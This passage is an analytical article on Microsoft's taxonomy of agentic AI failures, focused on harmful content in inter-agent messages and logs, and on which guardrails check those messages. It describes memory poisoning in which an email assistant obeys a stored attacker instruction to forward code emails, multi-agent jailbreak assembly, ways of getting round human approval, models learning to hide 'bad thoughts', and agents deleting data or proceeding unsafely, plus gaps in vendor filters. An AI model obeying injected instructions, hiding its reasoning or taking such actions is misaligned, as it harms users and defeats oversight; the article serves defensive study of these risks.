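# Intra-agent responsible AI issues: harmful content in messages between AI agents

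## Expert analysis: what Microsoft's taxonomy says and what it rests on

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and tools, and the agents coordinate by writing to each other. In April 2025 the Microsoft AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), a catalogue of the ways agent systems can fail. One category, "intra-agent Responsible AI (RAI) issues", concerns harmful content in messages between agents that reaches the user.

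Suppose a hotel chain uses three agents to report on its guest reviews. A planning agent hands out the work, a reading agent copies out the revealing passages, and a writing agent turns them into a report for a manager. One review contains a racist tirade. The reading agent copies it into an inter-agent message to the writing agent, which leaves it out of the report, so the system's final output is clean. The manager wonders why one hotel scored so badly and opens the transparency log, a record of the agents' raw outputs that lets users see how the system reached a result. The manager finds the tirade there. This is a responsible AI (RAI) harm, meaning harm to users or society from how an AI system behaves, as distinct from a security breach.

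Developers usually attach automatic checks, called guardrails, to an agent, a tool or a model. One kind is a content filter, a classifier that scores text for harmful content and blocks or flags anything above a threshold. A filter on the final report would have found nothing here, because the writing agent had already dropped the tirade. Whether any filter checks the earlier messages depends on the product and its settings. Many systems also keep a shared memory of stored text, such as a running summary, that agents read in later steps. If the reading agent saves the tirade there, another agent may read it long after the report is sent.

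### The entry and its two readings

The whitepaper's entry on this failure is a few lines long. Bryan and colleagues describe communications between agents that could include RAI harms "either exposed to the user during output" or included in transparency logging. They name one impact, user exposure to harmful material, and two effects, user harm and the erosion of trust. User harm, in their usage, includes physical and psychosocial harm. Erosion of trust means that a user loses confidence in a system, a process or an organization and deals with it differently afterwards. They consider this failure likely in systems that provide raw agent output as part of transparency.

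The taxonomy's sample scenario resembles the hotel manager's. A user wants to understand how a multi-agent system reached a decision and reviews the raw outputs of each agent. One agent's output contains harmful language that no filter has removed, and the user reads it. The taxonomy's description allows for harmful content to reach the user through either the final output or the log, but the scenario and the list of systems at risk deal only with the log. The log is probably the more interesting route, since an ordinary output filter has a chance to catch a harmful passage that survives into the final output.

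Bryan and colleagues use "intra-agent" for messages between agents, although the word suggests something that happens inside a single agent. "Inter-agent" would be the natural word.

The definition requires exposure to a user. Harmful text in a log that nobody opens matches the wording of the description but has none of the impact that the entry lists. A wider reading also counts harmful content that no person sees, if it influences other agents. In the hotel example, the writing agent might adopt the reviewer's prejudice and mark a hotel down because of where its staff come from. The manager would then receive a polite report with a skewed ranking and might never open the log.

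This wider reading extends Microsoft's text, and the whitepaper's own list of effects supports keeping the two separate. Bryan and colleagues use a separate effect, "incorrect decision-making", for decisions that go wrong because of flawed information or a flawed process. They list it under two of the neighbouring entries but not under this one. They come closest to the wider reading under another heading, "bias amplification", where they write that a biased agent may pass its bias on to other agents. But the sample scenario there has only one agent, which stores the misogynistic views a user keeps sharing in its memory and over time promotes them back to the user.

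The wider reading is also harder to prove than the narrow one. The narrow reading requires evidence that a person could see the content, while the wider one requires evidence that the content changed the receiving agent's behavior, and the agent might have gone wrong anyway.

### Safety or security, novel or existing

Bryan and colleagues classify 27 failure modes as either security or safety failures, and as either novel or existing. In announcing the taxonomy, Microsoft described a security failure as a loss of the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, such as when an attacker changes what the system is trying to do. Safety failures affect the responsible implementation of AI and often harm users or society, such as when a system gives some users worse service than others without being told to. Novel failures are unique to agentic AI, and nobody has observed them in generative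 AI without agents. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agentic ones, because agents make them more likely or more damaging.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Four entries: intra-agent RAI issues, harms of allocation, organizational knowledge loss, and prioritization leading to user safety issues | Six entries, among them multi-agent jailbreaks, agent compromise (an attacker takes control of an existing agent) and agent impersonation |
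| **Existing** | Seven entries, among them hallucinations, bias amplification, parasocial relationships and insufficient transparency | Ten entries, among them memory poisoning, indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) and loss of data provenance |

The intra-agent entry shares its cell with three others. Harms of allocation arise when agents have to balance the claims of several people. In the sample scenario, a system manages the calendars of staff around the world without being told whom to favour. It favours users in the United States, so colleagues elsewhere get worse working hours. Organizational knowledge loss is a form of overreliance, as when a company delegates its financial recordkeeping to an agentic system, the provider goes out of business, and no one at the company knows how to produce the accounts.

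Bryan and colleagues offer two scenarios for prioritization leading to user safety issues. In the first, an agent tasked with adding new entries to a database notices that storage is running out and deletes all the old entries to free up space. In the second, a laboratory system meant to produce a harmful compound goes ahead with the experiment even though people are in the room.

In these three cases, people suffer from something the system did or from giving up a skill. In the intra-agent case, the harm comes from reading text, and the decision the user was trying to understand may have been sound. The intra-agent case is also the only one of the four whose description applies solely to multi-agent systems. A single agent could also mismanage a calendar or empty a database.

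Multi-agent jailbreaks resemble intra-agent RAI issues in that the problem lies in a message from one agent to another. A jailbreak is a pattern of text that makes a system ignore its guardrails, and the common defence is to look for known patterns in what users type. In the whitepaper's scenario, an attacker works out how the agents connect and writes a prompt that contains no complete jailbreak. As the agents process it, the second-to-last agent produces the full jailbreak text and passes it to the final agent, which then follows the attacker's instructions. Bryan and colleagues classify this as a security issue because there is an attacker and the system loses its integrity, whereas an intra-agent RAI issue can arise without an attacker. The jailbreak text also need not be offensive, since it works by affecting the next agent, and a user who read it might only be puzzled.

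The wider reading falls somewhere between the two entries. As in the jailbreak entry, one agent's text changes what another agent does, but as in the RAI entry, the text is harmful and there is no attacker. The grid has no obvious place for this combination, apart from the sentence about biased agents.

### How Microsoft arrived at the list

Microsoft says it based the taxonomy on failures its red team had catalogued while testing the company's own agents, consultation with research, security and responsible-AI groups across the company, and interviews with outside practitioners who build agentic systems. Bryan and colleagues add that the team tested systems to induce failures, reviewed code and threat models, and spoke with researchers who were developing the next designs. They call the exercise a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists how a system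 could fail and traces the consequences.

Engineering teams that use this method usually also score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection. Bryan and colleagues publish no such scores, and they don't say how many practitioners they interviewed or which source led to which entry. Because their analysis covered both current systems and "envisaged future" ones, a reader cannot tell whether red teamers found abusive messages between agents in a real system or only thought they could occur.

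Microsoft has changed how it describes the taxonomy's basis. In its 2025 announcement, Microsoft spoke of grounding the taxonomy in "concrete and realistic failures". In June 2026, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* called the first version "largely forward-looking". The later description fits the intra-agent entry better. The entry describes a plausible mechanism, set out by people with good reason to know where agentic systems fail, but it gives no frequency and names no system in which the failure happened.

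The whitepaper's one measured case study concerns memory poisoning. The team built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it a memory that it could read and write on its own. The first email, sent by an attacker, contained an instruction to forward messages about the company's internal code to an outside address. The assistant stored the instruction and later obeyed it for 4 of 10 relevant emails. For the other six, it replied without checking its memory. When the team instructed the assistant to search its memory before every reply, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

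This experiment has no bearing on the narrow reading, because it involved no harmful language and no user looking at a log. It gives the wider reading a little support, since it shows that unreviewed text can stay in memory and influence an agent later. But the stored text was an explicit command. Controlled experiments would be needed to test whether a slur or a prejudiced remark, which commands nothing, would influence an agent in the same way.

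The taxonomy also offers no mitigation specific to this entry, although the 2025 announcement promised suggested strategies "for each harm category". Bryan and colleagues give general advice in seven areas, such as giving every agent its own identity, controlling who may write to memory, and separating agents from environments they don't need. The advice does not include filtering what agents write to each other, even though the sample scenario depends on that filter being missing.

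Some of the advice, however, favors giving users more information. Under user experience design, developers should make sure that the data needed for informed consent and effective auditing "exists and is available to the users". Under logging, they should capture an audit trail, partly because it gives users clarity. The grid's entry on insufficient transparency illustrates the need with an example in which employees sue over their annual rewards and the organization cannot account for the decisions because its agents kept no record. A developer who follows this advice builds the kind of system that the intra-agent entry lists as at risk. A system can be transparent and still protect users from harmful messages if it keeps a full record for auditors and shows users a checked version, but the whitepaper doesn't explain this.

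Pete Bryan, the taxonomy's lead author, did not treat the entry as urgent either. In *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), a press article on the whitepaper, he named agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning, and the bypassing of human approval as the challenges the team considered more immediate. All four are in the taxonomy's security column.

### Whether the failure is new

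Bryan and colleagues class the entry as novel, which by their definition means that nobody has observed it in generative AI without agents. The obvious counterexample is a single reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it gives an answer. Some products let users read the chain of thought, and a user who does so to see how the model got to its answer is in much the same position as the hotel manager with the log.

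OpenAI described this hazard four months after the whitepaper appeared, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card accompanied two models whose weights anyone can download and whose chain of thought is fully visible to developers. OpenAI had put no direct training pressure on the chain of thought because it wanted developers to be able to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Its earlier research had found that models punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. As a result, the chain of thought can contain language that falls short of OpenAI's safety policies, and OpenAI says developers should not show it to users without "further filtering, moderation, or summarization".

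OpenAI's gpt-oss models write their reasoning and their answers into separate channels. In its documentation of that format, OpenAI warns that messages in the reasoning channel do not meet the safety standards of final messages. OpenAI's developer guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends showing users a summary written by a second model that reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content, as the company does in ChatGPT.

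The exposure extended beyond OpenAI's models. According to *ReasoningShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unsafe reasoning, almost all reasoning models of the time showed users their full traces, including DeepSeek-R1, which came out three months before Microsoft's taxonomy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a study in which models' thinking was safe less often than their final answers.

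*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful reasoning, contains 56,931 labelled sentences from 1,018 traces. It includes only traces that earlier annotators had judged harmful or partly harmful, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such traces are. In all of them, a model went along with a harmful request, whereas the user in Microsoft's scenario made no such request.

Microsoft can reply with its definition of novelty, which gives failures in the communication between agents as its example of what can occur only in an agentic system. A model produces a chain of thought for its own use, whereas an inter-agent message has a sender and a recipient, which may have different instructions and come from different developers. The message may also carry material that the sender picked up from a tool or a web page. A system with a single model has no such messages, so it can't fail through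 them.

The reply is correct about the channel but does little to show that the harm is different. On the narrow reading, a person sees unfiltered text that a system produced while working on its answer, and it makes little difference to that person whether an agent wrote the text for itself or for another agent. The whitepaper is also inconsistent on this point. Under "loss of data provenance", Bryan and colleagues describe a system with controls that keep classified data out of its output. The data loses its labels as agents pass it along, and the user sees classified material when an agent justifies its decision. If the material were abusive rather than classified, this would be almost the same as the intra-agent entry, yet the whitepaper puts loss of data provenance in the "existing" row. A later taxonomy, *AgentDoG* (2026), drops the distinction and has a single category for harmful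 or offensive content in an agent's output, defined by what the text contains.

The entry has a stronger claim to be new on the wider reading, where the recipient matters because it acts on what it receives. Even there, a single model offers a partial parallel, since *ReasoningShield* found that unsafe reasoning makes an unsafe answer more likely. The entry is best understood as a known failure in a new place. That is fairly good news for developers, because OpenAI's remedy of a reviewed summary can be applied to a log of agent messages with little change. The same drawback applies, since a user who reads a summary is no longer checking the raw record.

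### The 2026 update

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026, after a year in which its red team had tested agentic systems in actual use. The second version adds seven failure modes:

- agentic supply chain compromise
- goal hijacking
- inter-agent trust escalation
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer screen
- session context contamination
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools
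- disclosure of a system's capabilities or architecture

All seven describe attacks or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Session context contamination is closest to the wider reading. An adversary introduces data early in a session, and the data biases the agent's later reasoning without triggering a safety control at any single step. But the definition requires an adversary, and the data need not be harmful in the RAI sense.

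The red team succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval, for instance by wearing people down with requests or by splitting a dangerous action into steps that each looked harmless. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, often in combination. Microsoft reports no finding on intra-agent RAI issues in its announcement. It says the year's work confirmed some of the first version's predictions and disproved others, without naming the disproved ones.

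That silence is weak evidence either way. In the engagements Microsoft describes, teams were looking for ways to steal data or move deeper into a network, so they had little reason to record foul language in a log. The new mitigations have the same focus. For high-risk systems, Microsoft now recommends that every inter-agent message carry a verifiable claim about who sent it. This check would stop an impostor but not the hotel's tirade, because the reading agent really did send it.

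The announcement mentions no removals from the first version, but it does not reproduce the revised grid, so it is unclear whether the intra-agent entry remains or how it is worded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published two months after the update, still cites the original 2025 whitepaper.

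## Product documentation: which messages a content filter checks

Microsoft's scenario depends on a missing filter. Vendors' documentation lists which filters run by default and which ones developers have to add. It can show that a filter is missing, but not how often harmful text gets through as a result.

### Where a check can sit

Suppose the hotel chain rebuilds its review system around four agents. A manager asks why one hotel's scores have fallen. A planner splits the question into tasks, a researcher searches a database of reviews, a critic checks whether the evidence is sound, and a writer produces the report. The researcher finds the racist tirade, saves it to shared memory with its other extracts, and sends them all to the critic. The critic recommends leaving the tirade out of the report and quotes a line of it to identify the review. The writer leaves it out.

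| Point in the run | What a check there would examine |
|---|---|
| User input | The manager's question, which is harmless |
| Model call | Everything an agent's model receives, then everything it writes |
| Tool call and response | The researcher's search query, then the reviews that come back, including the tirade |
| Message between agents | The researcher's extracts and the critic's comments, both of which contain the tirade or part of it |
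| Shared memory | The extracts that the researcher saved |
| Final output | The report, which is clean |
| Log display | The raw output of all four agents, at the moment the manager opens it |

Checks on user input and final output would both pass this run.

### Checks at the edges of a system

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agent systems, the agent-level checks are input and output guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an input guardrail checks only what reaches the first agent, and an output guardrail checks only the final agent's answer. A tool guardrail covers the function tools a developer attaches it to. In the hotel's chain, the agent-level guardrails check what the planner receives and what the writer delivers. An agent-level hate-speech guardrail attached to the critic would not run, because the critic is neither the first agent nor the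 last.

A tool guardrail on the review search could inspect the reviews before the researcher reads them and replace the tirade with a rejection message. But according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a reference page for the same toolkit, tool guardrails work only on function tools, which developers define in their own code. They don't run on OpenAI's hosted tools or on the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files.

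By default, an input guardrail runs alongside the first agent to save time, so the agent may already have used tools when the guardrail stops the run. Developers can make the guardrail finish first, but this slows the response. They also have to decide what the guardrail looks for, because a guardrail in the SDK is a function that the developer writes. OpenAI's example catches users who want help with their math homework.

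Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models and agents through a cloud service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guardrail on a Bedrock agent applies to the prompts that people or programs send to the agent and to the responses it returns. If the hotel's four agents were separate Bedrock agents, each with its own guardrail, their messages to each other would presumably count as prompts and responses. A guardrail only on the system's entry point would miss those messages.

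### Filters on every model call

Content filters can check internal messages between agents. An agent's message begins as a completion, the text that a model returns in answer to a prompt. Cloud vendors can filter completions at the model endpoint, the address to which software sends its prompts, and the filter works the same way whether the completion goes to a user or to another agent. If the researcher and the critic both use a filtered endpoint, the filter checks the tirade when the researcher's model receives the reviews, when that model writes out the extracts, and when the critic's model receives them.

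According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, a content filter is on by default for every OpenAI model on its Azure cloud except Whisper, which transcribes speech. For text models, the filter checks prompts and completions for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. When text exceeds the threshold, the request fails and returns an error that names the category. Amazon Bedrock checks a call only if the developer names a guardrail in the request. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail then evaluates the input and, if that passes, the model's response.

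The gap occurs when a developer relies on checks at the system's edge, or when one agent runs on an unfiltered model. Suppose the researcher runs on one of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models on the hotel chain's own server, with no filter, while the critic uses a filtered endpoint. The endpoint would protect the critic by rejecting its prompt, because the prompt contains the tirade. But the researcher's raw output may already be in the log, where the manager can read it.

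Even a filtered endpoint lets some harmful text through. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* describes four grades of text (safe, low, medium and high), and the default setting blocks medium and high. Low-severity hate includes stereotypes, prejudiced views and slurs quoted directly in the media. A stereotype about the hotel's staff might therefore pass, and on the wider reading of this failure it could skew the ranking. Microsoft trained and tested the text filter on eight languages (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese) and cautions that quality may vary in others, so the filter may work less well on the hotel chain's Turkish and Polish reviews.

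The "low" threshold blocks the most content because it flags everything from low severity upwards, while "high" blocks the least because it flags only the most severe content. Microsoft labels them the other way round, calling "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive. A developer who relied on those labels and chose "high" for safety would get the weakest setting other than no filter.

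### When an agent's guardrail replaces the model's

In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, developers can attach a guardrail to an agent as well as to a model. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points where a guardrail can scan text: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points are in preview. There is no separate point for messages between agents, shared memory or log display. Microsoft defines user input as "the prompt sent to a model or agent", which might cover a message from another agent, but it defines output as the final completion sent to the user.

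An agent's guardrail fully overrides the guardrail on its model. In Microsoft's example, a developer sets a violence filter on a model's input and output, then gives the agent its own guardrail, which also covers input and output but has no violence control for tools. No filter then checks the model's tool calls or the tools' responses for violence. If the researcher contacts the critic through a tool call, as happens in some systems, its message could go unchecked even though its model has a filter.

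The defaults also depend on how the developer built the agent. An ordinary Foundry agent without a custom guardrail inherits its model's guardrail. A hosted agent, which runs the developer's own code on Microsoft's platform, has no content safety guardrail unless the developer specifies one in the `rai_config` setting, according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, though the model behind it may still have its own filter. Foundry's guardrails also don't cover agents that a company built elsewhere and registered on the platform.

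### Checks between agents

Newer products come closer to checking messages in transit. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced guardrails at a gateway, a checkpoint that handles agents' calls to tools, models and other agents. The gateway can check the input of every call that passes through it, and an agent cannot skip the check because the gateway sits outside the agents' code. If the hotel chain routed all messages through the gateway, a guardrail there could stop the tirade between the researcher and the critic. The guardrail would not check messages sent by another route.

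A day earlier, AWS had released a more flexible tool, an API that developers can call to check text at any step of an agent's work (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). It checks for hate, violence, sexual content, insults and misconduct, and returns scores without blocking anything. The developer's application can then block the text, let it pass, ask the agent to try again or record the result. Developers can check memory as well as messages this way, but only where they have added a call to the API.

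AWS also raises the concern behind the wider reading, though not in those terms. In *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API*, it walks through a customer support conversation with only one agent and warns that a model's intermediate output might contain harmful content that influences its reasoning.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for safety controls on agents, defines eight points at which a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. One comes just before each model call and covers the full context that the model is about to receive. That context includes any message from another agent and anything the agent has read from memory, so a harmful-content policy there would check both before the model receives them. On its Foundry blog, Microsoft describes the standard as having five key checkpoints, including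 "state", which is presumably the closest to a check on shared memory.

None of these guides includes a check when a person opens a log, which is when the harm in Microsoft's scenario occurs. A filter earlier in the run may not prevent that harm. Prowler, a cloud security company, reported that when a Bedrock guardrail blocks a message, the user's input and the model's response remain in the logs in plain text. Prowler was concerned about credit card numbers, but the logs could also keep abusive messages that the guardrail blocked.

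### A worked example

An invented example shows how a small rate of harmful messages turns into exposures. Suppose a system completes 10,000 runs a day, each run contains 20 internal messages, and 0.1% of messages are harmful. Assume too that each message is harmful or harmless independently of the others. The chance that a run contains at least one harmful message is then

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.0198,

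or about 198 runs a day. If users open 5% of logs, whatever the logs contain, and read each one through, about 10 exposures follow.

Now add a filter that catches 90% of harmful messages. About 20 runs a day still contain one that the filter missed, which leaves about 1 exposure. But suppose the filter also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages. Over 20 messages the errors add up:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095.

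The system sends 200,000 messages a day, of which 200 are harmful. The filter catches 180 of those but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 85% of its flags are mistakes. About 9.5% of runs, or about 950 a day, would contain at least one false alarm. If each flag stops a run, the developer interrupts hundreds of runs to prevent nine exposures.

The weakest assumption is that the messages are independent. In the hotel example, the researcher's message and the critic's reply contain the same tirade. If harmful messages came in groups of four, the 200 messages would fall in about 50 runs, and exposures would drop to two or three. The filter's mistakes would cluster too, since a filter that misses a phrase once will probably miss the copies.

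Users don't open logs at random either. The manager opened this one because of a strange score, which the tirade had helped cause. If users opened half the logs of affected runs, there would be about 100 exposures a day instead of 10. A developer would need to know which logs people open, as well as how many.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares four remedies using the same invented figures. "Exposures" is the number of times a person opens a log that still shows a harmful message.

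| Remedy | Exposures a day | Harmful messages that reach other agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 10 | 200 | None |
| Filter every message | About 1, if the log omits blocked text | About 20 | False alarms in about 950 runs |
| Filter when a user opens a log | About 1 | 200 | False alarms in about 48 of the 500 logs that users open |
| Show a summary | Depends on the model that writes and checks it | 200 | Users cannot check the raw record |
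| Restrict raw logs to auditors | None among users; about 2 among auditors who open 1% of logs | 200 | Users lose the record |

Filtering at display is probably the right choice for anyone concerned only with what users read. It achieves the same reduction as filtering every message but checks 10,000 messages a day instead of 200,000. Its false alarms also do less damage, because each one hides a harmless passage from one reader without affecting the run.

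A summary can also protect users, as OpenAI's advice on raw chains of thought suggests, but its value depends on its source. In its 2026 update, Microsoft recommends that a system asking a person to approve an action summarize the underlying tool calls rather than rely on the agent's own description. The same precaution makes sense for logs. A summary based on the writer's account of its work might never mention the tirade, while one based on the full record could report that the researcher found an abusive review and the critic excluded it.

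Restricting access moves some of the exposure to unpleasant material from users to auditors. That may still be an improvement, since auditors can expect it and prepare.

Filtering reduces influence on other agents only if it covers every message and checks each one before the next agent reads it. The same applies to shared memory, where experiments suggest that cleaning a finished summary can be too late. Filtering only the final output or the log would still expose the critic and the writer to the tirade while they work.

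A developer can reduce the disruption from false alarms by varying how the application responds to flags. If the check only returns scores, the application could ask an agent to rewrite a flagged message and stop the run only when the score is high. For a milder passage, it could let the run continue and hide the passage in the log. This keeps most runs going, but mildly prejudiced text would still reach the next agent, and such text may be the most likely to bias a decision without anyone noticing.

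### Logging advice and the raw log

Adversa AI, a security vendor, proposes sending internal messages through the same filters as final outputs and redacting sensitive terms before they enter the log. Filtering the messages addresses both exposure and influence. Redaction protects people who read the log, but it may destroy evidence. If the tirade is never logged, an auditor cannot find out that the researcher passed it on, or that the critic read it before giving its advice.

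In Microsoft's 2025 whitepaper, Bryan and colleagues favour giving users records that can expose them to harmful messages. They also ask developers to design logs that allow "timely detection" of the failures in the taxonomy, which include harmful messages between agents, so the same logs that expose users to these messages also help reveal the problem. They recommend letting users modify what a system has stored in memory, but users may have to read harmful content to do so. Microsoft now promotes tracing every agent run in Foundry, from model calls to tool calls, to help customers diagnose failures.

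A filtered view for users would ease the conflict, but it could hide what the manager opened the log to find. If the display silently removes an abusive review, the manager avoids the language but may also miss the reason for the hotel's bad score. A better display would label the passage as hateful language, show which agent wrote it and where it came from, and let the manager decide whether to open it.

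## Controlled experiments: what passes between agents behind a clean final output

Two studies from 2026 recorded the messages agents write to each other and compared them with the final output. Neither tests Microsoft's scenario, in which a user opens a log and reads something harmful. The first measures private data rather than harmful language, and the second measures hostile language in simulated discussions that have no user or log. They still help to answer the narrower questions of whether a clean final output is a sign of clean messages and whether harmful text changes what the next agent writes.

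### Private data behind a clean answer

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) built 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In one, an agent books a follow-up appointment for a patient and checks the insurance with the billing department. Each scenario has a "vault" of sensitive fields, such as diagnoses and social security numbers, and an "allowed set" of the fields the task requires. The median vault holds 29 fields and the median allowed set three. Two experts from the relevant profession rated every field, and the allowed set includes only fields that both considered at least probably required.

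The team ran the scenarios on five models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It ran each scenario with a single agent and again with a coordinator that delegates to a worker. After dropping 21 failed runs, it had 4,979 traces, each a full record of one run.

A leak occurs when text in a channel reveals a vault field outside the allowed set. Software first looks for planted marker strings and for recognizable formats such as card numbers. A language model then judges whether the remaining text paraphrases a protected field, and a similarity score above 0.72 counts as a leak. A message about a patient's diabetes treatment therefore counts even if it omits the diagnosis code. One leaked field is enough to count the whole trace as leaking through that channel.

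| Version and channel | Traces with a leak |
|---|---|
| Single agent, final output | 43.2% |
| Two agents, final output | 27.2% |
| Two agents, inter-agent messages | 68.8% |
| Two agents, shared memory | 46.7% |
| Two agents, any of the three | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent made the final output cleaner but exposed more data overall. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that agents tend to pass on a task's full context when they delegate it. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

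Messages leaked in 69.3% of traces without an attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks, so the leaks did not depend on an attacker. In separate tests of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was 28–35%. Attacks in the main data cannot explain this difference, although the team says they do, because the rate there was 69.3% even without an attack. Differences in the scenarios or the set-up are a likelier cause, so the headline rate may not apply to other systems.

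The team's smaller test, with 100 scenarios per model, included system logs and came closest to Microsoft's scenario. All five models wrote sensitive data to the logs in more than 60% of scenarios (85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), while their final outputs stayed almost clean. A log can therefore contain sensitive data that the final output omits, though the test didn't include a reader of the logs.

### What the 41.7% counts

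In 2,076 of the 4,979 traces (41.7%), the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory leaked. About 3,430 traces leaked somewhere, so checking only final outputs would miss about 60% of the traces that leaked. The abstract understates this by saying that such checks miss 41.7% "of violations", and *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) repeats the abstract's wording.

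The last column of this table applies the same calculation to each model.

| Model | Output leaked | Messages leaked | Leaking traces with a clean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in both places, but when it did leak, an output check would usually have missed the leak. One explanation is that safety training makes models more careful with users than with other agents, but the benchmark can't confirm this. *Loose Lips* (2026), a paper on privacy in conversations between agents, points out that such benchmarks don't separate the effects of model capability, dialogue and an agent's role.

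Harmful language might follow the same pattern, but probably at a much lower rate. Agents forward private fields because they look useful for the task, and slurs rarely look useful. The hotel chain is an exception because the tirade helped explain a low score, which gave the researcher a reason to copy it. The comparison with private data probably holds best in systems that handle reviews, complaints or moderation queues.

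### Whether sharing inside one system is a leak

One objection is that the agents belong to the same system. If a clinic's scheduling agent sends too much information to the clinic's verification agent, and nobody else reads the message, it is unclear who has been harmed.

El Yagoubi and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish policy violations, a higher risk of later exposure, and actual breaches, in which an unauthorized party obtains the data. Their benchmark mainly measures policy violations, and they don't claim that every leak is an actual breach. They base their reply on data minimization, the legal principle that an organization should use and share only the personal data it needs. The European Union's data protection regulation contains this principle, and US health privacy rules have a similar "minimum necessary" standard. On a strict reading, an unnecessary copy may break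 the rules even if no outsider sees it. Each extra copy is also another place where an attacker or a misconfigured logging system could expose the data.

This reply works for medical records but not for harmful language, because no comparable principle makes an insult wrong when only software reads it. The insult has to reach a person (the narrow reading of Microsoft's entry) or change what another agent does (the wider reading). The 68.8% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often intra-agent RAI issues occur.

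Ogundoyin and Ikram meet the objection differently, by counting a disclosure only if the recipient was not authorized to have the data. They reused 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios with another model, Qwen3-32B, and found at least one unauthorized disclosure in 60.6–62.8% of them. When they added agents to form a coordinator with six workers, with no attack, the protected value reached one of the added agents in 35.3% of scenarios. With seven agents in a two-level hierarchy, it did so in 49.9%.

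This is useful support from a second group, although it uses the first group's scenarios. Changing only the software framework changed the amount of leakage 150-fold, so a developer can learn little from a single rate.

*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested newer models than the original five and found that Claude Opus 5 leaked private data in 32.5% of tasks in the agent framework Claude Code and in 43.6% in another, OpenClaw. Over repeated runs, the rates rose to 46.0% and 58.0%. Newer models therefore still leak, but because these rates cover whole tasks, they don't show whether messages between agents leak more than the models' outputs.

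### Defences that stop at the output

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested defences on a smaller set of attack-free scenarios, which they chose because the tasks invite disclosure. Without a defence, outputs leaked more often than internal channels. This is the reverse of the main result, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

| Defence | Final output | Messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
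| Instructions to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 6% | 30% |
| Output sanitizer | 1% | 31% |

The sanitizer removed nearly all the leaks from outputs and none from messages. Vendors' documentation would lead a developer to expect this.

The team then built an interceptor that masks forbidden fields in messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In a separate test of 50 scenarios, banning agents from sharing any sensitive data with each other reduced task success to 35–65%.

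The interceptor had a list of the exact fields to mask, an advantage that a hate-speech filter lacks. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a filter that had to detect protected values without such a list. It reduced disclosures from 96.7% to 29.25%, and detector misses accounted for 95.5% of the remaining disclosures.

The filter also considers who will receive a message. It preserved 94.1% of authorized disclosures, whereas redacting everything sensitive preserved only 20.5%. Filtering by recipient could also help with harmful content. The hotel chain's critic agent may need to read the tirade to judge whether it is evidence, but the writer only needs to know that the researcher found an abusive review.

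### Hostility that survives a summary

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, measured hostile language directly. They simulated Reddit-style discussions, each starting with a post from the site's politics forum, in which a short chain of agents replied in turn. The first agent had instructions to be hostile in one version of each discussion and constructive in the other, while the later agents had the same neutral instructions in both. The researchers ran 200 such pairs with everything else fixed, including the random settings, so a difference in the later replies should come from the first agent's tone.

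Each later agent read the previous message and a running summary of the discussion, which a model updated after every message. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored messages and summaries for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated scores above 0.5 as toxic.

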